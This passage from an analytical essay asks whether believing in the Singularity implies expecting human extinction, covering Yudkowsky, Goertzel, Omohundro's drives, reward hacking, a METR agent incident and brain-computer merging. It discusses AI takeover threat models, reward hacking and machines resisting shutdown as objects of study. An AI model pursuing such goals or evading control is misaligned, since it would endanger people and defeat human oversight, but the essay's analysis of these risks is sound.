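Extrapolated volition gives humans more protection than a machine that obeys an objective morality. Such a machine might turn everyone into hedonium, as in Bostrom's example. A machine that followed extrapolated volition would do so only if extrapolated people agreed. They might agree, since Yudkowsky accepted that the procedure would adopt the conclusion of any moral argument that would convince every open-minded person who heard it. In that case, people would die out because of a decision they would have made themselves.

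Nobody knew how to build Friendly AI. Yudkowsky conceded that the technical challenge might be too hard and that some of the remaining problems might be impossible or ill-defined. He also said the essay had become obsolete within two days.

### "The easier problem"

The 2004 essay was much more pessimistic than *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky now divided the task into keeping a goal constant through self-modification, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for its goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity. He thought keeping the goal constant was relatively straightforward in theory and avoiding extinction was the hard part. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

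He contrasted this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". To do that, researchers need only try things until they find a few that work, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into a system that improves itself. Faster computers help with this kind of blind search, but not with understanding how to make a system friendly.

Yudkowsky thought any given "meddling dabbler" was unlikely to build a superintelligence, but he expected a great many to try. If 200 independent projects each had a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 87%, even though each researcher could correctly believe that their own project was probably harmless.

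In a chapter drafted two years later, Yudkowsky (2006) was more cautious about prediction. He contrasted civil engineers with alchemists. An engineer cannot predict whether an arbitrary structure will hold thirty tons, but can design a bridge that will. An alchemist expects gold without knowing of any process that would produce it. Yudkowsky feared that AI researchers would expect friendliness in the same way. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is not deadly if you know that you don't know. The danger, in his view, is that someone wrongly believes they have built one and switches it on.

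Oxford University Press published the chapter in 2008 as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In 2010, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described the Singularity Institute's work in similar terms. It gave the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, which is compatible with a risk of any size.

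According to Goertzel, when the institute opened in 2000, its supporters thought Yudkowsky might announce a solution any day. Over time, Goertzel writes, Yudkowsky became more impressed by how hard it was to define "friendly" and to make a machine keep friendly goals as it became superintelligent. He also came to doubt whether human reasoning was good enough for the job. By 2023–2024 the institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had concluded that extinction was the default. Yudkowsky put that conclusion into the title of his 2025 book with Soares.

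### One conditional, two forecasts

Yudkowsky's history does not by itself prove that a person can consistently believe in the Singularity without expecting extinction. People often fail to notice what their beliefs imply, and Yudkowsky may have seen only later what his early views implied. To settle the question, we have to examine whether believing in the Singularity logically commits a person to expecting extinction.

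The claim that humanity will go extinct unless somebody builds Friendly AI in time is conditional. A skydiver who insists on a parachute agrees that the fall would kill her without one, but she expects to land safely. Similarly, how likely a believer thinks extinction is depends on whether they expect Friendly AI to be built in time.

Suppose a believer puts the probability of extinction, given the Singularity, at 95% without Friendly AI and 2% with it. If they are 90% confident that developers will succeed in making the first superintelligence Friendly, the probability of extinction is:

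0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.113, or 11.3%

If their confidence in success is only 5%, the probability becomes:

0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.904, or 90.4%

With these figures, extinction is more likely than not whenever the chance of success is below about 48%. Yudkowsky moved toward expecting extinction, though he did not use this calculation. He still expected an intelligence explosion but lost confidence that anyone would make it safe.

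The loss of confidence was more serious because he also believed, as he had argued in 2000, that trying to suppress a technology only hands it to outlaws. A hard problem only causes delay if everyone will wait for the answer, but someone who thinks nobody will wait has to expect failure.

A person can also call for Friendly AI while rejecting the conditional. Suppose they think an ordinary superintelligence would have only a 5% chance of killing everyone, and that careful design could reduce this to 1%. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save 320 million lives in expectation. Someone who calls for Friendly AI therefore concedes only that careful design would improve things enough to justify the effort. They don't have to expect things to go badly without it, let alone expect things to go badly overall.

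### Precaution and prediction

In 2001, Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to explain the difference between a conservative assumption and a forecast. The bridge's planners should assume that half as many drivers will pay as they expect when they set the budget, and that ten times as many will cross, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks, when they design the structure.

He chose his assumptions for Friendly AI in the same way. He said designers should assume that the machine goes from human level to superintelligence in weeks or hours, that it has advanced nanotechnology, that nobody can shut it down, and that its programmers have made fundamental philosophical errors. Several of these assumptions later became premises in arguments for expecting extinction, but a designer can adopt them all without believing any of them.

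Yudkowsky, however, wrote that he pictured an extremely rapid takeoff partly because it was the conservative assumption and also because he thought it the most likely one. When the same claim is used as both a safety margin and a forecast, a reader can easily lose track of which one the evidence has to support.

Goertzel thought that members of the institute lost track of it too. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), he told Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, about a guest lecture that Anna Salamon of the institute had given to his class at Rutgers University in 2010. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AI was almost sure to destroy humanity unless its makers based it carefully on an explicit theory of Friendliness. When he asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would almost certainly not be friendly.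 He objected that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then said that there was at least some risk, and that with so much at stake it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel was right that defending the precaution "better safe than sorry" does not support the prediction "almost sure". The precaution can still be sound, but delaying AI is also risky, which he thought supporters of the precaution ignored. Many people die every day from diseases that advanced AI might cure, and he suspected that humanity would need such machines to survive its other dangerous technologies.

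### The Scary Idea

Goertzel had good reason to care about the difference. He was trying to build artificial general intelligence, the institute had helped fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and for a time he held the title of its director of research. When he described his latest work on his blog, commenters told him that creating such a machine without a proof of its friendliness was equivalent to killing everyone. He replied in an October 2010 post, which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also carries on its website.

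He gave the name "Scary Idea" to the claim that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about an involuntary end to the human race. He could not find a clear argument for it, so he constructed one from what its supporters had told him:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values could soon drift into having little or no respect for them.
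3. Once AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and humans will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly design, it is highly likely to produce a machine that does not respect humans' right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, though he thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that would discourage a machine from crushing other minds. In the 2012 dialogue he called the claim irrelevant. He proposed to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like design, raise it carefully, and make it part of society.

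This is a good answer to the claim as it stands. Yudkowsky had used the same vast space of possible minds in his 2006 draft to show that people cannot assume a machine will think as they do. He wrote that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Nobody can predict from the size of that space which designs developers will choose, because they do not choose at random.

But a careful upbringing may not be enough. Children learn kindness from kind parents partly because they are born with human brains. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that people who wanted to give AI a short list of moral laws were imagining how an attentive human student would interpret the laws and assuming that a machine would do the same.

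Goertzel doubted that human values were particularly fragile, since they have changed throughout history and already take many forms. But the people who held those values all had much the same emotions. Yudkowsky worried about a machine that lacked some of those emotions. If human psychology has hundreds of drives and the programmers transfer ten, the machine will ignore the others whenever they conflict with those ten.

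Even if values are fragile in this sense, it does not follow that people will die. Yudkowsky mentions the story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots protect human life and prevent distress but care nothing for liberty. He regarded humankind's future in that story as lost, though its people are alive. A machine that lacks only a few human values is more likely to cause that kind of catastrophe than extinction, provided it values human life. Yudkowsky expected careless developers to fail much more completely, so that the machine would pursue something like smiling faces. That expectation rests on the difficulty of transferring any human value at all, not on the fragility of the whole set.

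Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not say how likely. He considered it very unlikely before some machine had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he expected the path to that point to be fairly gradual, in which case people would have warning.

The premise that a takeoff without a proof would very probably end in disaster matters most, because it comes close to restating the conclusion. The claims about random minds and fragile values are reasons for believing it, but neither is strong enough to justify "highly likely" for a machine whose makers have tried to make it friendly. Goertzel had no strong opinion about the odds of disaster, which he thought depended on features of the machine that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

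Goertzel was more worried that malicious people would use early AI systems for destruction. He also accepted that AI could wipe out humanity in the worst case. In 2010 he complained that people treated a possible outcome as though they had shown it to be likely, and in 2015 he made the same complaint about discussions of Bostrom's book.

### Can anyone prove that a machine is safe?

Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AI was feasible. A proof about a computer program is mathematical, so to apply it to a physical machine, people must assume that they have the laws of physics right, and physicists have revised those laws before. People would also need to define "safety" or "friendliness" as a precise goal, and he thought human values were too vague and changeable for that. He called coherent extrapolated volition a great idea for science fiction but "incredibly infeasible".

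He suspected a deeper obstacle, which was that a highly intelligent system running on a realistic amount of computing power probably has to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he considered a possible path to provable safety, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

The difficulty of stating the goal is a more serious problem than the dependence on physics. Even a flawless proof that a machine will pursue its goal doesn't protect anyone if the goal is wrong. A proof that depends on physics would still be worth a great deal if its assumptions were well tested, just as people rely on bridges whose safety depends on physics.

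Anyone who shares his doubt about proofs but accepts the Scary Idea should expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, because on their view only a provably Friendly machine is safe and probably nobody can build one. This is the person in the earlier calculation who gave Friendly AI a 5% chance and put the probability of extinction at 90.4%. Goertzel avoids this conclusion because he denies that an unproven machine is so dangerous. If the probability of extinction without a proof is 10% instead of 95%, the overall probability of extinction falls to 9.6%.

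He proposed experiments as an alternative. Developers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, robot butlers and scientists' assistants, study their ethics as well as their abilities, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over people and restrain dangerous technologies. The plan works only if the early systems stay controllable while people study them, so takeoff must not be both early and sudden. It also assumes that weak systems show how strong ones will behave, but a machine too weak to overpower people has reason to behave well whatever its goals are.

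### Muehlhauser's answer

In the 2012 dialogue, Muehlhauser publicly conceded that the Scary Idea was commonly held at the institute and that nobody had ever published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He shared Goertzel's frustration and wished that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written something like Chalmers's paper ten years earlier. He promised to write up the arguments for the Scary Idea, or for whatever he ended up believing after trying to formalise them.

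His paper with Salamon claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. Goertzel found this almost obvious and called it "plain vanilla Singularitarianism", which he, Kurzweil and Vinge could all accept. A leading critic of the institute and its own director therefore agreed that the published case for the Singularity did not include an argument that extinction was likely.

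Muehlhauser based his positive argument on Omohundro's drives. He asked Goertzel to imagine a machine vastly better than humans at achieving its goals, whose goal was to reshape every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He thought the machine would be unlikely to change that goal, since changing it would mean fewer Mickey Mouses.

Goertzel called the goal stupid and "out of sync with the Cosmos", a phrase he admitted he could not make precise. His better objection was that a machine like this might be impossible to build. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with other kinds of intelligent process, so a real system might be driven partly by processes that do not represent any goal, and it might drift from some goals towards others as it deals with the world. He had no rigorous argument for this, but he pointed out that the institute had none for the opposite view.

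He also argued that Omohundro's drives would arise only among AI systems that competed for resources. He was wrong about the machines Muehlhauser had in mind. A machine whose goal is to make as many Mickey Mouses as possible has reason to use every molecule and to avoid being switched off, even if it has no rivals. So the two men's real disagreement was about whether powerful AI would have one fixed, ambitious goal.

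Bostrom, Carlsmith, and Yudkowsky and Soares have since published long arguments about the danger, so the complaint that there is nothing to read about it no longer holds. These writers disagree about how likely disaster is.

### What trained systems have shown

In 2012 neither man had a powerful general AI system to examine. Developers have since built many without any proof that they are safe, studying them along the way. Goertzel recommended roughly this approach, but companies have followed it in competition with one another, and humanity has not stopped to plan the next steps together.

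Developers train these systems on human writing and then reward the behaviour they like, so we can learn little about them from the claim about picking a mind at random. However, a system may learn to get the reward in a way its developers did not intend.

The video-game systems that Dung describes did this when they collected points by moving in circles. Yudkowsky gave a larger-scale example of the same behavior in 2004, in which users press a reward button whenever an AI pleases them, and the AI might then fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

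The game systems give some support to the premise about fragile values, because a goal close to what the developers meant led to behaviour they did not want at all. They are much weaker evidence that an unproven machine would deny humans' right to exist, because they had no information about people and going round in circles is far less drastic than rebuilding the solar system.

The incident is weaker evidence that unproven machines would deny humans' right to exist. Nothing in METR's main finding suggests that the agents wanted to hurt anyone. They do seem to have treated outsiders as irrelevant to the task, and according to the arguments for extinction, a sufficiently powerful machine needs only to be indifferent to people to kill them. Nobody can estimate from a single incident how common such behaviour is, because uneventful tests do not lead to investigations.

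Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. This fits Goertzel's expectation of a gradual path rather than a hard takeoff. But the researchers could not rule out a rapid acceleration later, which would leave people less time for the experiments Goertzel recommended.

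## Would merging with machines avert the danger?

Yudkowsky and Goertzel both pictured superintelligence as a machine that people would build and then have to live with. Many believers in the Singularity instead expect people to become the superintelligence themselves by merging their minds with machines through brain implants, gradual replacement of brain parts or uploading. If that happened, nobody would need to persuade a separate machine to spare humanity.

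### The hopeful case

Vinge called the building of superhuman minds out of human ones "intelligence amplification". He thought it was very likely an easier road than AI, because human brains already contain solutions to the hardest problems. He counted ordinary tools as amplification, and suggested that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He also wanted human–computer teams in chess tournaments, software that takes guidance from its users as well as giving it, and direct links to the brain. Even 100 bits per second, he wrote, would be of great use to stroke victims. (A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.)

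Kurzweil expects machines to become extra parts of people's own minds, so in his picture they do not overtake anybody. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he forecast that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, that microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would later connect it to computers, and that the Singularity would come in 2045. He predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He kept the main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), and according to R&D World, he told *The Guardian* that he expects intelligence to "expand a millionfold" by 2045.

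Kurzweil discusses the dangers, including engineered viruses, self-replicating nanotechnology and hostile AI. In 2005 he conceded that no purely technical defence would hold against a hostile superintelligence, because a greater intelligence can get around whatever a lesser one sets up. But he opposed giving up the technologies because he thought a ban would drive them underground and deprive people of the cures they could bring. For safety, he relied mainly on AI growing out of society as a whole and ending up inside people's bodies and brains, where he thought it would reflect human values because it would be human.

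Elon Musk founded Neuralink, a brain-implant company, in 2016. At its public presentation in July 2019, he said that even a benign AI would leave people behind, but that a fast enough link to the brain would let them come along. He thinks people have already half merged with their phones, but that typing with their thumbs is too slow. He describes AI as a possible third layer of the mind, above the limbic system, which handles drives and emotions, and the cortex, which plans. The cortex is much more intelligent than the limbic system, yet it spends a lot of its time satisfying the limbic system's drives. Musk hopes an AI layer would serve the other two in the same way.

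In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Altman argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so it is better to be on one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he guessed, humans would be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. The merge could involve electrodes in the brain or everybody becoming close friends with a chatbot, and he thought it had already begun, since people were following instructions from their phones.

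Altman later co-founded Merge Labs, a company that aims to connect biological and artificial intelligence. OpenAI invested in January 2026, in a funding round that SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026) puts at about $250 million. OpenAI wrote in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) that it invested because brain interfaces will give people a more natural way to use AI. The announcement does not mention conflict between species.

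Chalmers makes the most careful case. He expects enhanced or emulated humans to keep basic human values, which are imperfect in ways people understand well. He concludes that reaching superhuman intelligence through enhancement or emulation has much to recommend it from the standpoint of human self-interest, and that perhaps people should encourage the research.

Put together, the argument has four steps:

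1. Something will become superintelligent.
2. Humans can get there first, or at the same time, by merging with machines.
3. A mind that grows out of a human mind starts with human values.
4. A superintelligence with human values would not wipe out humanity.

The third step is the attractive one because it addresses Yudkowsky's worry that programmers might transfer ten human drives to a machine and leave out hundreds. A merged mind would have all of them from the start, including those nobody has identified, so no programmer would have to list them.

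Merging with machines would avert the danger only if it happens before or at the same time as machine superintelligence arrives, the human part of the merged mind stays in control, and human values survive the enhancement.

### Merging in time

Neuralink put its first implant into a patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. In *The Merge*, a magazine profile of Arbaugh, Vance describes how a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, the part of the brain that directs movement. An accident had paralysed Arbaugh from the neck down, but he can now move a cursor by thinking about it. By late January 2026 the company had 21 participants, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). In November it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage test that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s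 Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, puts the latest count at more than 30 and notes that the implant is still investigational.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, usually by having a person click on targets in a grid. A correct click earns more bits when the grid has more targets, and wrong clicks lower the score. With about a thousand targets, one correct click a second and no mistakes comes to roughly 10 bits per second. In October 2026 Neuralink claimed a record of 11.32 and said this was better than most able-bodied people manage. The Indian news site ETV Bharat (2026) points out that nobody has independently checked that comparison. The previous record was 10.39, according to Łysoń (2026) in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*.

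In 2017, a volunteer in a Stanford study reached 3.7 bits per second. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* quotes Musk predicting that Neuralink would beat the world record "by orders of magnitude" in the years to come. The rise from 3.7 to 11.32 took more than nine years, a doubling about every six years. At that rate, the record would pass 100 bits per second, the speed Vinge wanted for stroke victims, in the mid-2040s. This is a crude projection from two points, and Łysoń warns that results from different laboratories are not really comparable, but it does not suggest that a merger will begin in the next few years.

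Implants from other groups have helped patients communicate. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a person with a spinal cord injury who typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of the words wrong. Paradromics, another implant company, gave its device to its first trial participant in June 2026 and plans to enrol ten people, according to Entrepreneur's *She Couldn’t Speak Until a Revolutionary Brain Implant*. The first participant has talked by phone with her grandchildren through a computer-generated voice.

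All these devices restore some of the abilities lost to injury or disease. None has made a healthy person better at mathematics or planning, which an implant would have to do before it could lead to superintelligence.

AI has advanced faster than brain implants. The Anthropic engineers in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. Even if they exaggerated a good deal, no implant has given anyone a similar gain. Developers can also copy a better model onto thousands of computers at once, whereas each new implant requires an operation. If the number of people with Neuralink implants doubled every year from 30, it would take 28 years to reach the world's population.

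One person merging with a machine might be enough to block the four-step argument, if that merger produced the first superintelligence. But even one merger would require a kind of implant that nobody knows how to make.

Kurzweil expects machines to match humans in 2029 and brain-computer links to arrive in the 2030s, so human-level AI would exist for some years before any merger. This gap does little harm if takeoff is soft, as Kurzweil, who extrapolates smooth curves, expects. Someone who expects a hard takeoff cannot share his optimism, because the first human-level machines would reach superintelligence before people could merge with them.

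An optimist can reply that AI will speed up work on implants. OpenAI has promised to help Merge Labs with scientific AI models, and Neuralink trained the software behind its record on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity. With this software, some users need ten minutes a week to recalibrate their implants instead of ten minutes a day. AI will probably help a great deal with decoding, but it can do less about surgery, healing and the years it takes to establish an implant's long-term safety. The merger was also supposed to give people a trustworthy superintelligence, but if designing a true merger takes superhuman ability, they will need one before they can merge.

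In that case it matters what the machines want. Hudson (2017), a blogger who replied to Altman's essay, objected that the idea of a merge in which human intelligence starts to accelerate "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Machines that wanted this would already be friendly, so people would be safe with or without implants.

Chalmers also thinks it entirely possible that other kinds of AI will come first, and he thinks stopping research on them is probably unrealistic. If Altman is right that the world is already in the singularity, the merger he recommended is late, unless using a phone counts as merging.

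### Who would be steering?

Even if the implants arrive in time, people would be safe with a merged mind only if its human part decided what the whole mind did. Whether it could depends partly on how much a human brain can decide in a second.

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025) estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Champions who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded first memorise its arrangement, one of about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup>. They take in those 65 bits in around five and a half seconds, a rate of just under 12 bits per second. The senses take in about a billion bits per second, but the brain discards nearly all of it. Zheng and Meister suggest that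 Musk might as well use a telephone as a Neuralink implant, because they predict that he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

The implant figures fit this estimate rather well. Neuralink says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, so its record of 11.32 may be near the human limit rather than the start of rapid improvement. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims that the company's device can transfer more than 200 bits per second. That extra capacity is useful if the brain has more to send, but someone who makes 10 bits' worth of choices a second would leave 95% of it unused.

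A short calculation shows what a faster link could add. At five bits a word:

- An ordinary typist at 40 words a minute produces 3.3 bits per second. A perfect link would raise this to 10, a threefold gain.
- A person talking at 150 words a minute already produces 12.5, so a perfect link would add nothing.
- If a task takes an hour, with 50 minutes of thinking and 10 of typing, a link that made the typing instantaneous would make the person 1.2 times as fast.

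Suppose that the machine part of a merged mind processes 1,000 words a second, or 5,000 bits, spread over many copies. If its human partner types, one bit in 1,500 comes from the human. A perfect link raises the human share to one in 500. If the machine part then becomes a hundred times faster, that share falls to one in 50,000, far lower than it was with typing before the speedup.

Two other neuroscientists, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, objected in 2025 that the brain works at more than 10 bits per second, since the estimate leaves out fast and mostly unconscious processes like those that control movement. They have a point, but steering requires deliberate choices. A more promising reply for the optimist is that implants might reach thoughts before they enter the bottleneck, or even let a person think about several things at once. Zheng and Meister find it puzzling that a brain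 with billions of neurons does only one thing at a time, and nobody can be sure this limit is permanent until it is explained.

A person could keep control of a merged mind even at a low bit rate, because ten bits are enough to choose one of 1,024 plans. A government minister runs a department by making a few dozen decisions a day and leaving officials to fill in the rest. This works if the officials describe the options honestly and carry out the minister's decisions, but it fails if they want something else, because the minister sees only the options they present and reads only their account of the results. The human in a merged mind would depend on the machine part in the same way. A merger at 10 bits per second therefore seems to require an aligned machine, although merging was meant to make alignment unnecessary.

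The newest interfaces show how this dependence could grow. Neuralink's software can move a cursor straight to the target it infers the user wants. OpenAI expects future interfaces to rely on AI that can interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy signals. This is convenient, but the person decides less as the software guesses more. Paradromics' chief executive said that his company's device can detect words whether the patient tries to say them, imagines them or only listens to them. A system that acts on brain signals has to distinguish intentions from passing thoughts, because people have many thoughts they would not want carried out.

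Musk's comparison with the cortex is the best argument that merging would avert the danger, because it is a real case of a more intelligent system serving a simpler one. But the cortex and the limbic system evolved together in one body and die together, while an AI layer could run on computers elsewhere and might outlive the person it served. The cortex also doesn't serve the limbic system that reliably. People used it to invent contraception, and they sometimes reason themselves into fasting to death.

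Vinge's human–computer teams have been tried in chess, which provides a small test. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, recounts in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) how two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an open tournament in 2005 against teams that included grandmasters. They won because they were good at managing their machines. Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner can seldom correct them and may well make their play worse. If the same happened in business or war, anyone who let the human part of a merged mind decide would lose to a rival who did not. Vinge argued similarly that built-in rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine weaker than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous, unrestricted machines.

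### Better brains instead of faster links

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence at all. Surgery can cause infection and bleeding, and electrodes can move. A paralysed person may accept these risks, but a healthy one can get most of the same benefits from a screen and a keyboard. The eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large area of cortex interprets them, so thinking is not limited by a shortage of incoming data. People could not simply download knowledge, because each brain stores ideas in its own way.

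Some of this looks less daunting than it did in 2014. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports on a man who used an implant independently every day for two years. Merge Labs hopes to avoid electrodes and says on its hiring page that it wants to connect with neurons using molecules. But Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, finds that the safety evidence is fragmented and comes from small, sometimes overlapping groups of patients, and concludes that nobody should treat any design as generally safe. Safer implants also would not answer Bostrom's main objection, which is that the brain itself has to improve.

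Biological enhancement would improve human intelligence directly. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much parents could raise their child's expected IQ by choosing among several embryos. If one couple's embryos vary with a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points, the best of ten would be about 11.5 points above the couple's average, and the best of a hundred about 18.8. This assumes that geneticists could predict intelligence from DNA far better than they can now. The resulting people would have ordinary human brains and upbringings, so there is little reason to fear they would be indifferent to human life.

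Time is also a problem for biological enhancement. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 25 in 2053, and more rounds of selection would take more decades unless scientists learned to breed several generations of cells in the laboratory. Bostrom expects biological enhancement to be feasible but thinks machines could eventually become much more intelligent than enhanced humans. The most plausible use of enhancement is to produce people clever enough to solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares like this idea, but they also want an international ban on superhuman AI to give these people time to grow up.

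Uploading would remove the cause of the steering problem, because an uploaded mind has no slow biological part. All of it runs on a computer, so all of it can speed up. At a thousand times human speed, it could do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. If the copy was good, it would also start with a complete set of human values. Whether the upload would be the original person is a separate question.

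Making a good copy of a human brain is very hard. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many, and a wiring map is not yet a working emulation. Bostrom warned that researchers who partly understood the brain might copy some of its methods into an AI before they could copy a whole person. They would then have a powerful machine with human-like learning and no human values. He also noted that a world of uploads would still face a second transition, when somebody built an artificial mind that surpassed them. An advocate can answer that fast-thinking uploads would be far better than present-day humans at preparing for it, which is a good answer if they have enough time and want the same things we do.

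### Human values, enlarged

A merged or uploaded mind may begin with human values and still be dangerous. The argument's fourth step is that a superintelligence with human values would not wipe out humanity, but people with ordinary human values have wiped out other peoples. This was Vinge's main reason for doubting that intelligence amplification would be safer than AI. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". He argued that humans evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and that a creature designed from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon".

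If one person in a hundred would use overwhelming power ruthlessly, and a hundred people become superintelligent, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is ruthless. The others might be able to restrain that person if they had all grown in power at about the same rate. So it is safer for many people to merge with machines at the same time than for a few to go first, and an operation that only some people can afford would increase the danger. Kurzweil expects the technology to become cheap, as mobile phones did. It probably would in time, though an elite that improved itself rapidly might need only a short lead to overpower everyone else.

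Even a kind person's values could change once they became an emulation. Chalmers expects their basic values to carry over, but not all of their other values. An emulation that values its own survival, for example, might come to care more about emulations than about biological people. Designers might also adjust an emulation's values after starting it up, and small mistakes could accumulate as it improved itself. Chalmers says that starting with values we approve of does not guarantee that they will last until superintelligence.

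Vinge's version of the worry does not depend on mistakes. He thought a mind that stayed the same size could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating loop of tape. It would have to grow, and when it had grown great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?" Nobody can say whether a superintelligence would feel tender towards its original self, as adults usually do towards the children they once were, or feel less, as people do for the fish they descend from.

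Still, this condition seems the easiest of the three to meet. A mind that has loved particular people starts much closer to goodwill than one trained to earn rewards, and it would have reasons to keep its values as it grew. Humans with great power over others often neglect or exploit them but seldom want everybody dead, so a world of amplified humans looks more likely to end in domination than in extinction.

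### A rival forecast or a remedy?

People who expect humans to merge with machines can use that expectation against the forecast of extinction in two easily confused ways. One is to offer a rival forecast, as Kurzweil does. He expects merger to happen because people will adopt each improvement as they adopted phones and glasses, and he sees extinction as a danger along the way. Someone who agrees with him about the dates, the slow takeoff and the values can fully believe in the Singularity and expect humanity, or its enhanced descendants, to flourish.

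Musk, and Altman in 2017, proposed merging with machines as a remedy, which presupposes a danger. Altman argued for merging because he expected conflict if humans and machines remained separate species, and the alternative he described was for humans to fade into a side branch of evolution. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* makes a similar argument. It says that people will probably gamble on AI, that it is hard to imagine how they will keep their grasp on the world without new breakthroughs, and that merging with machines will, it hopes, be one of them. None of these views requires expecting extinction, but their case for merging is only as strong as their reasons for thinking that unmerged humans would be in trouble.

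How far the remedy lowers the risk depends on all three conditions together. Suppose a person thinks that, given the Singularity, the probability of extinction is 50% without a successful merger and 5% with one. They give a 20% chance that merger comes in time, a 50% chance that the human part steers if it does, and a 70% chance that human values then survive. The chance of a successful merger is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7%, and the probability of extinction is:

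0.07 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.50 = 0.469, or 46.9%

Merger has lowered this person's estimate by about three percentage points. Someone as hopeful as Kurzweil might put each condition at 90%, which makes a successful merger 72.9% likely:

0.729 × 0.05 + 0.271 × 0.50 = 0.172, or 17.2%

On present evidence, the low figure for timing is much easier to defend than the high one. After almost three years of human trials, the leading company has a few dozen patients who can steer a cursor about as well as other people use a mouse. Merger could still become important if AI progress slowed, or if governments held it back for a few decades, but most of the safety would then come from the delay.

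## If machines replace or absorb humans, is that extinction?

If everybody merged with machines and nothing went wrong, there might one day be no biological humans left. No machine would have killed anyone, and some of the minds that remained might remember childhoods in human bodies. One person could call this humanity's greatest success and another could call it the end of the human race, even if they agreed on every fact, because "human extinction" has at least four meanings:

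1. Biological extinction: no biological humans remain.
2. Personal extinction: nobody alive today survives, and nor do any children or later descendants born to them. An upload counts as a survivor only if it really is the person whose brain it copies.
3. The end of the lineage: nothing that grew out of humanity remains, including minds that people built.
4. The loss of value: what humans care about most has gone, even if some humans are still alive.

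A person can expect extinction in one of these senses and not in the others. Suppose a believer in the Singularity thinks it will lead to one of five outcomes:

- 10%: a machine kills everyone for their atoms.
- 45%: everyone merges with machines gradually.
- 15%: everyone uploads at once, in a process that destroys their brains.
- 10%: everyone agrees to have no more children and to leave the world to machines.
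- 20%: humans live on, but machines permanently hold all the power.

She expects extinction only in the biological sense, which she gives a probability of 80%. Her probability of personal extinction is 20% if being uploaded all at once counts as survival, and 35% if it counts as death. If she thinks that machines people chose as their heirs would continue the human lineage, but that a machine that killed everyone would not, her probability that the lineage ends is 10%. If she thinks that only the killing and the permanent loss of power would destroy what humans value, her probability of that loss is 30%.

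### Torres's types and Bostrom's catastrophe

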